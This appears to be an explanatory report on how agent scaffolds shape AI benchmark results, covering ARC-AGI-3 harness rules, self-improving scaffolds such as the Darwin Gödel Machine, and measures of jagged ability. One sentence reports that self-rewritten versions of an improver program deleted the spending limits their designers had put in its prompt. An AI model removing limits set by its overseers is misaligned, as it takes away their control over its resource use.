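Across 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. Those shares are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold appear only together, their effects can't be separated. When Bulut kept only the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%. On a second benchmark with much more overlap, the model's share was 88% and the scaffold's was 8%.

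The studies also differ in the type of task. Most of those that found small effects tested programming, where a command line gives the model access to nearly everything it needs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web research and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold where separate roles plan, act and review. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

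The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 probably overstates the effect of the loop. ReAct had a different set of tools, and two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus 4.7 by similar amounts. The figure also excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault between Anthropic's service and the test. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

Starace predicted, before collecting any data, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. As models improve, the scaffold may therefore become unimportant for work they find easy but still matter for work near the limit of their ability.

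Some models may also do best in the scaffold that their developer trained them to use. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in a plain command-line scaffold. For GPT-5.4 the gap was only about 4 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in the plain scaffold than in the results Anthropic reported. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested five model families, each in a scaffold associated with that family and in a neutral one. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its associated scaffold, GLM scored 6.8 points lower, and Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a developer's own scaffold is the best one for its model.

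The opposite problem is a scaffold that fits the test too well because engineers kept adjusting it after an agent failed. In an extreme case, one of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, included worked examples that overlapped with the test questions, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). A high score with such a scaffold is weak evidence of how the agent would handle new customers.

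### Typical or best-case scaffold

Gundlach and colleagues suggest two rules for choosing a scaffold, and a definition of AGI could adopt either. Testers can use the scaffold that people will actually use, or they can try several and take the best result. The choice can affect whether a model passes. Dan and colleagues report that Inkling solved 84.1% of tasks in a scaffold called Pi, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode. With a pass mark of 90%, Inkling would pass under the best-result rule but fail under the other rule if people used Pi or mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would pass in all three scaffolds.

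Fixing the scaffold suits an employer, but the rule has to name a version and a date, because popular scaffolds are updated more than twice a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. The rule also has to allow different scaffolds for different models if people use them that way in practice. HAL's team originally assumed that one scaffold could serve every model, but began considering model-specific scaffolds after the Opus 4.5 result.

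The best-case rule suits a safety institute, but the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will overstate the true score by about 2.5 points on average. As with tuned prompts, the remedy is to report the chosen scaffold's score on a fresh set of tasks.

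Even the best of several scaffolds gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues (2023) tried to compare the improvements from scaffolds and similar techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. According to Gundlach and colleagues, some of the techniques in that study had gains of 10 to 100, and a scaffold called LATS had a gain of about 10. Those figures are for 2023 models. METR's comparison and the later programming studies suggest that a new general-purpose scaffold would now add much less in programming, though Starace's results suggest more room for improvement in research tasks.

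The fixed scaffold seems the better rule for testing the claim that a machine matches people across most cognitive work, but testers should use the same scaffold for every task. If engineers can choose a different scaffold for each benchmark, part of the generality comes from them. They have to recognise that one job needs a planner and another a plain loop, which an employer would expect a person in the same post to work out alone. Testers could still allow many specialised scaffolds if the machine chooses among them.

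## ARC-AGI-3 under different scaffold rules

Testers who use one scaffold for every task must still decide how much it should do for the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores either far below the human baseline or level with it, depending on this choice. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and publishes scores under two sets of rules.

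ARC Prize says an AGI could "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition is about how well a system learns, while OpenAI's and DeepMind's are about what it can do. A system that had mastered every profession but took ten times as long as a person to learn a new card game would not meet this definition.

### Games without instructions

On each turn, the player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely on ideas that people pick up early in life, such as gravity and objects that persist when hidden. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned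 so far.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains why most of the games are secret. ARC Prize suspected that AI companies had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. Only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", used to test commercial models through the companies' servers, and the last 55 are for ARC Prize's annual competition.

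Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions the machine needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a, it earns (h/a)² of the credit, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. The baseline is the median among only the people who completed the level. Later levels carry more weight. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can offset credit lost to extra actions on another level but not credit lost by leaving a level unfinished.

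Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each level of a five-level game. A machine takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, then fails the last. With weights of 1 to 5, it scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 32%, despite completing four of the five levels.

This formula counts only moves in the game as actions, so it does not penalize reasoning. The people had at most 30 minutes per game, while a machine can reason for as long as its budget allows.

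### The case for a minimal scaffold

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize tested every model without tools and with the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%.

ARC Prize set these rules because it did not want "to measure the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for these particular games. People who come to its testing centre have had no training or briefing on strategy, and ARC Prize thought the model should start the same way. It argued that an AGI would not need engineers to prepare it for each new task.

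ARC Prize released a scaffold that replays recorded human solutions to the public games, to show how much preparation can raise a score. This seems to be the Human Intelligence Harness, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 95.3% on those games. The score doesn't measure any model's intelligence, and the scaffold would be useless on a game with no recorded solution.

ARC Prize also tested a scaffold from Duke University that let the model search its past moves and observations with Python code. The Duke team built it using three public games. ARC Prize then tried it on all 25, most of which the team had not seen. On a variant of one game, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

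ARC Prize took this as clear evidence that a scaffold's success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example doesn't quite support that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the team had worked with, so the scaffold carried over to one new game and not to the other. It also scored 50.2% overall on the community leaderboard. Even if it scored 100% on the three familiar games, it must have averaged about 43% on the remaining 22, far above what any model scored without a scaffold at the time. The Duke team had mostly added a better way to use the past, which helps in many games.

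### OpenAI's objection

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the best score to 7.8%. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the weak performance to the scaffold.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded that reasoning after every action but kept the model's earlier moves and short notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens, while a game can run to several hundred.

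OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a history that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A company's own product settings contain no advice about puzzle games, so they are not the kind of help that ARC Prize had set out to exclude, although they are not neutral.

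A scaffold called Schema raised the same model's score much further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with it. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan moves. If the model scored below 80% on a game, it got another run at a higher effort setting and the better score counted, which accounts for some of the gain. The model worked out each game's rules itself, but it used a method that engineers had designed for this test.

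### GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two scaffolds. In the minimal Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each reasoning-effort setting.

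| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
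| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two scores that news reports usually compare, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The differences within the Provider Adapter column are too small to mean much, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

The large gap probably reflects unfinished games more than wasted moves. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings, there were 480 combinations, and Astra solved only 167 in both scaffolds. With the Provider Adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens on those 167 and was about 3.7 times as fast across all the runs.

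In the bottom row of the table, Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even though reasoning effort was set to "none", which should have left little or no private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the Provider Adapter handles the history, unless the model still reasons privately at that setting. Scores with only one of the two features turned on would settle the question, but neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI has published any.

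The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its title. In OpenAI's July experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%, though on the public games. The features let Astra show its ability, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, achieved much less with them.

### Efficient in moves but not in money

With the Provider Adapter at "max", Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

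People are still much cheaper. That run cost $17,300 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved. Even for a game that only two in ten people could solve, that comes to about $69 per solution. If a definition of AGI capped the machine's budget at a human's pay, Astra would fail with either scaffold.

ARC Prize points out that most of the testers' fee pays for their time and willingness to take part. The energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. ARC Prize's definition of AGI doesn't specify which resource "efficiently" refers to, but ARC Prize chose actions for this test. Astra is about twice as efficient as people in actions but several times less efficient in dollars.

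### Is preserved reasoning outside help?

The best argument for counting preserved reasoning as part of the model is that people keep their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* aims to give people and machines the same procedure, so that neither has extra information. The Standard harness follows this rule in one sense, since both see the same screens. But the human testers could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. If they had been left with only their notes after each move, the human baseline might be quite different.

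OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and sells them that way. The Provider Adapter gives the model back its own output, much as Otto's notebook gives him back what he wrote, so using it is very different from replaying a human solution.

The Standard harness does, however, let a model retain information between turns. Everything in its visible reply carries over, so it can write down any plan or rule it will need. Astra did this with some skill, inventing a compact shorthand for object positions and the order of its planned moves. It still lost a good deal of information, but deciding what to write down for later is itself a useful ability. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

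Testers can't read the preserved reasoning because the provider keeps it hidden, so they have to trust that it contains only the model's own work. The Standard harness doesn't fully solve this problem, since ARC Prize acknowledges that a company could still run tools behind its servers. But every extra feature the provider controls makes the result harder to check.

The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of the claim that a machine learns new games as well as people do. It is general, comes with the product, and gives the machine a continuity that the human players also had. The Standard score is better evidence of how well a model manages when it has to keep its own notes.

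ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests each model with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize plans to label and report the two separately from now on.

### Later models

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize again found large gaps between the two scaffolds in its December results. The table combines those figures with the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the scaffold.

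| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (scaffold not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The top model depends on the scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness. The Standard harness is more informative for comparing the best models, because their Provider Adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they barely differ.

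The annual competition is stricter, requiring entries to run offline on modest hardware and winners to publish their code. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an openly available Qwen model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and save what they learn in files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

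### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it kept to this after Astra's result. It calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. But the games are small and predictable, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike much of the real world. A definition of AGI that covers any skill a human can acquire also includes comforting a patient or running a small business, and 55 puzzle games provide little evidence about either.

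ARC Prize expects an AGI to solve the games with the Standard harness, which no model has done yet. The best score with that harness is 81.2%, up from 0.5% in March, so a model could solve them soon. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. Faisal says it will include tasks that require a machine to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

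## Scaffolds a model builds for itself

GPT-6 Astra was given a record of its moves and a place to run code, and it wrote programs that modelled ARC-AGI-3's games. Models in the Schema scaffold did the same, but with much more direction. The case for crediting a model with the result is stronger if it supplies the method as well as the moves. The strength of that case depends on what the model built, what people gave it to start with and how long the building took.

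### Three grades

Self-built scaffolds differ in whether they contain code that runs and whether they outlast the task.

| Grade | What the model makes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Text it writes and later reads, including any shorthand it invents | Until the task ends |
| Task programs | Code it writes and runs to do the task | Until the task ends |
| Lasting changes | Edits to the agent's own code, including its instructions, tools and loop | Into later tasks |

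In the login example, the program that tested every form on the website began as a task program. It became a lasting change when the agent saved it for the next bug report.

Notes can also outlast a task. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold in which the model saves instructions, facts, programs and roles for subagents. Some entries last for one session, while others stay available in later sessions if the agent requests it. If the scaffold loads a note into the agent's instructions for later tasks, the note is a lasting change to the agent, because instructions are part of its code.

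### Astra's notation and tools

In S5I5, a game with coloured mechanisms that change length and rotate, Astra wrote itself the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The plan lists, in order, the changes to make to the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. Another note gave the point on the screen to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)". ARC Prize had seen other models keep such notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. It calls the notation a shorthand because the notation is not a full programming language.

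Astra's task programs come from a different set-up, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), built by the Duke University team whose earlier scaffold ARC Prize had tried. PRO-LONG gives a coding agent a complete log of its actions, its plans and the resulting screens, and the agent searches the log with code. The prompt is only about 30 lines long and doesn't tell the model to simulate the games. A rival scaffold, WorldModeler, uses about 600 lines that tell the model to write a simulator and keep updating it.

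With PRO-LONG, Astra wrote programs to read the board, simulate the game and plan moves. In TU93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with maze_solver.py, then added combat_solver.py for the fighting rules and patrol_solver.py for the patrols. It used sync_state.py to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize's human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

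An older model, GPT-5.5, did something similar in M0R0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. It wrote a simulator and searched it for routes, some more than 50 actions long. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% when it had the same coding tools but no log.

That comparison also shows how much the human-designed log contributed. Across the 25 public games, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. When Fox and colleagues deleted the model's own files after every call, the score with the log barely changed, at 40.7%, while the score without it fell to 19.9%. With the full history available, the model could apparently reconstruct whatever it had lost. But it needed to be able to write code, since adding Python to plain text search raised the score from 27.2% to 38.3%.

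Programs also add a lot to what notes can do. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two models 2,000 actions on each public game and varied which parts of the scaffold the models could change during play.

| What the model could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 21.1% |
| Its memory | 59.3% | 25.9% |
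| Its memory, skills, tools and automatic checks | 77.5% | 38.2% |

On TR87, Terra scored 1.5% when it could change only its memory and 100% when it could also write tools. But on TN36, Opus 4.8 scored 18.5% with the fixed scaffold and 3.6% when it could change everything.

### Programs that improve themselves

The idea of a model rewriting its own scaffold is older than these games. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the "improver", that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. GPT-4 produced strategies such as genetic algorithms, which combine and alter the best solutions found so far. An improver developed on one problem also did better than the original on five others, including 3SAT, a classic logic problem, where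 the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, repeated self-improvement made the results worse.

A year later, in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a model write whole agents. The model described a new design, programmed it, tested it and added it to an archive that informed the next design. The resulting agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 14.4 percentage points on a set of maths problems. But the designing agent never changed, and in the puzzle experiments GPT-4 designed agents that ran on GPT-3.5.

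Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, combined the two ideas, so that the agent that solves the tasks also rewrites itself. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps:

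1. It picks a parent from the archive of agents. A high score improves an agent's chances and having many offspring reduces them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, up to 200 for the strongest agents.
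5. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive lets the search return to an agent that looked unpromising. Twice in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent, a change lowered the score, but later changes built on it and surpassed all earlier scores. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version. They were also worse when the original agent wrote every change, which suggests the agents had become better at improving themselves.

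The table gives the scores before and after 80 rounds, then the results of testing the evolved agents with a new model or benchmark. Polyglot is a set of programming tasks in several languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
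| SWE-bench agent, switched to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, tried on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tried on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

In another test, an agent that had evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them. This transfer is plausible because some of the changes help with almost any program. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages. The best agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them, so some of the gain may come from using more computation per task.

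### Continual Harness and other recent work

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it picks parent agents or maintains its archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends it by making the part that generates new agents editable too, and applies it to tasks beyond programming. *Self-Harness* (2026) uses a more cautious method, in which a fixed model proposes limited edits to its scaffold and the system accepts only those that pass its tests. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

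*Continual Harness* (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that the agent revises while it plays, without starting again. The agent can edit its system prompt, memory, subagents and "skills", which are saved Python routines. Periodically, and whenever the agent finishes a level or loses a game, a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of play and rewrites all four. Each memory entry has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule confirmed repeatedly in play.

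Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $774, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hermes, another agent that can save skills, scored 8.25% for $5,674 with the same model. Saved skills produced 62% of the actions Continual Harness took. Hermes also wrote many useful programs but kept discarding them. Only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls saved a skill or a memory.

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness, 70 against 64, but it averaged 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on those levels, while Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times. The stopping rules exaggerate this difference, because Continual Harness had to stop working on a level after five times the baseline and Hermes could continue. But the rules can't explain much of the gap in scores, since a level that takes more than five times the baseline earns less than 4% of the credit.

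Other scaffolds have scored much higher on these games. By the end of July, ARC Prize's community leaderboard listed three whose builders reported scores of 99% or more. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap. Human guidance may also contribute, since one of the three, WorldModeler, comes with 600 lines of instructions.

Whether Continual Harness makes lasting changes depends on what counts as a task. Its skills carry over from one level to the next, but it starts each game with no prior information. If the task is a whole game, the skills are task programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clearer example of lasting change, because its evolved agent uses the same code on every new bug.

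### Does the model deserve the credit?

The case for counting self-built scaffolds as the model's own ability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People get credit for what they do with tools they make.
2. The model made its own scaffold, and no human supplied the solution.
3. So what the model does with the scaffold is its own ability.

The first premise is stronger than the parity argument for tools, because that argument also has to cover tools made by someone else. A carpenter who builds a guide to cut 100 identical shelves has shown more skill than one who buys the guide. But a carpenter who built the guide last month has a head start, so the premise supports giving credit for skill more than for speed.

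The second premise is only partly true of the systems above, because people wrote the starting scaffold for each one. Hu and colleagues gave their model a framework of under 100 lines and, in most runs, a set of hand-designed agents to build on. Wang and colleagues started their models on ARC-AGI-3 with VISTA, a scaffold that engineers had already developed for such games. A command line and a file editor are more like the desk and computer an employer gives any new recruit, and a strong model may not need much more. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, found that hand-made tools hurt its model and that letting it improvise worked better.

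The model that builds a scaffold may also differ from the model that uses it. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes and o3-mini used them, so the result gives little evidence about whether o3-mini could have built the scaffold. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) notes that a capable coding agent can repair its own scaffold, but a small or specialised one needs an outside model to do it. Only scaffolds that a model wrote itself should count towards a claim about its ability.

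People usually supply the scores that guide the search as well. Programmers wrote the SWE-bench tests used to separate good changes from bad ones in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Wang and colleagues had three models revise their scaffolds using only their own judgement instead. The models' average score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

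Even with the test results, revising the scaffold was a poor use of the budget. It raised the average only from 67.6% to 69.7%, while making five separate attempts with the original scaffold and using the tests to pick a correct one gave 82.0%. So a rising score during a search may mostly reflect repeated attempts. Revision can also remove guidance. When Zelikman and colleagues wrote spending limits into their first improver's prompt, later versions deleted them.

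Some feedback is part of the task rather than outside help. A game shows the player when a level is complete, and a programmer sees when a program crashes. A sensible rule would let the machine use any feedback that a person doing the job would get, but not the answers to the tasks it is scored on.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let the models improve their scaffolds on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, picked the version that scored best on 10 others, and tested it on 34 that the search had never used. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Gemini scored 68.41 with a scaffold evolved with Claude Opus, below the 73.89 it scored with the original. The Darwin Gödel Machine may have transferred better because its first agent had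 crude tools and an older model, which left general faults to fix.

A scaffold that fails to transfer doesn't necessarily weaken a claim of AGI. Astra's patrol solver would be useless in most other games, just as the carpenter's guide is useless for making chairs. The ability to build a suitable tool for each new job is what has to transfer. Astra built a separate set of tools for every game, which is better evidence of that ability than one scaffold that works on many similar tasks. But a machine that builds its tools from scratch has to spend the building time again on every job.

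### Ten hours to build, six minutes to use

Suppose a person needs an hour for each of a series of similar tasks, and testers also allow the machine an hour per task. The machine spends ten hours building a framework, then finishes each task in six minutes. The number of tasks it completes within the limit depends on how the testers count those ten hours.

| Building time | 1 task | 5 tasks | 12 tasks | 100 tasks |
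|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged to the first task | 0 | 4 | 11 | 99 |
| Spread over all the tasks | 0 | 0 | 12 | 100 |
| Ignored | 1 | 5 | 12 | 100 |

If the testers spread the 10 hours over n tasks, each task takes 10/n + 0.1 hours. This is less than an hour when n exceeds 10/0.9, or about 11.1, so the machine passes only if there are at least 12 tasks. With five tasks, each one takes two hours and six minutes, and the machine fails them all. Counting all 10 hours against the first task is more lenient here, because the machine then passes the other four, which is enough if the pass mark is 80%.

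In practice, the money and time spent building a scaffold can take much longer to recover. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, added the fixed cost of designing an agent to the cost of running it on each question, then compared the cost per correct answer with that of simple hand-designed agents. On two of four benchmarks, the automated design paid for itself only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never did. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks. If the resulting agent saved 54 minutes a task, as in the example, it would need 374 tasks to make up that time. These figures rightly include the failed designs, because those took money and time too.

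The time a model spends building a scaffold can fairly be ignored if it built the scaffold before it knew what the tasks would be. The best reason to ignore it is that we don't count a lawyer's years at law school as time spent on the first client's case. Ignoring it is less fair when the model builds the scaffold in response to the tasks, because a person with ten hours to prepare might also write a program that does each task in minutes. The model and the person should then get the same preparation time.

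Spreading the building time across tasks suits an employer who can predict how many similar tasks will come up. A tester, however, could choose almost any number of tasks and so determine the verdict. Ng's proposed test avoids this problem because the clock starts for both the machine and the person when a judge reveals the job, which lasts several days. The machine can then decide whether building a scaffold is worthwhile. If the job consisted of 16 of these one-hour tasks, a machine that built one first would finish in 11.6 hours, well ahead of the person. With only eight tasks, it would still be building when the person finished.

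## Uneven abilities and how to combine them

Once testers have chosen the people, time, budget, tools and scaffold, they get a separate score for each kind of task. They then have to combine those scores to decide whether a system is AGI. This is hard because AI systems have jagged profiles, meaning they are far above the human level on some tasks and far below it on others.

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Because the tasks look similar, users can't easily tell which ones to hand over. A small change in wording or formatting can also turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

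### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on this unevenness. They measure how far a model is from the human average on each task, in units of the standard deviation among people:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then clip z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result doesn't swamp the rest. The list of clipped z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J:

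J = √((1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. If J is 0, the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a system that is equally bad at every task counts as perfectly smooth.

The worked example uses two tests. On AIME 2025, a 15-question maths exam, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, a z-score of 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, a z-score of -1.02. These two z-scores give a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests and gained more on the puzzles, so the average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 while J fell to 0.91.

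People are uneven too, so a model's J is hard to interpret without knowing how uneven people are. Suppose scores on the two tests followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5. The average person would then have a J of about 0.4. Gemini 3 Pro's profile on these tests would be unusual for a person but not extreme, since about 7% of people would be at least as uneven. Only about one in 400 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

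Two tests are far too few for a verdict, and the example also mixes human comparison groups. The people who take AIME are strong at maths, so a comparison with the general public would give both models higher maths scores and a larger J. Clipping, by contrast, can make J understate the peaks, because a model that solves famous open problems gets the same 3 as one that beats 99.9% of people.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the formula. Morris and colleagues describe three options: cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, and the tasks people actually use AI for. Lists of practical skills are easier for an employer to interpret but can be too long to manage. One European database has about 14,000 entries. Theories of cognition have only ten or twenty main categories, and the best-known attempt to score AGI uses one of these theories.

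### Ten domains of human ability

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide that ability into ten domains, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test scores tend to correlate across people. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Most major IQ tests now draw on the theory.

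Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
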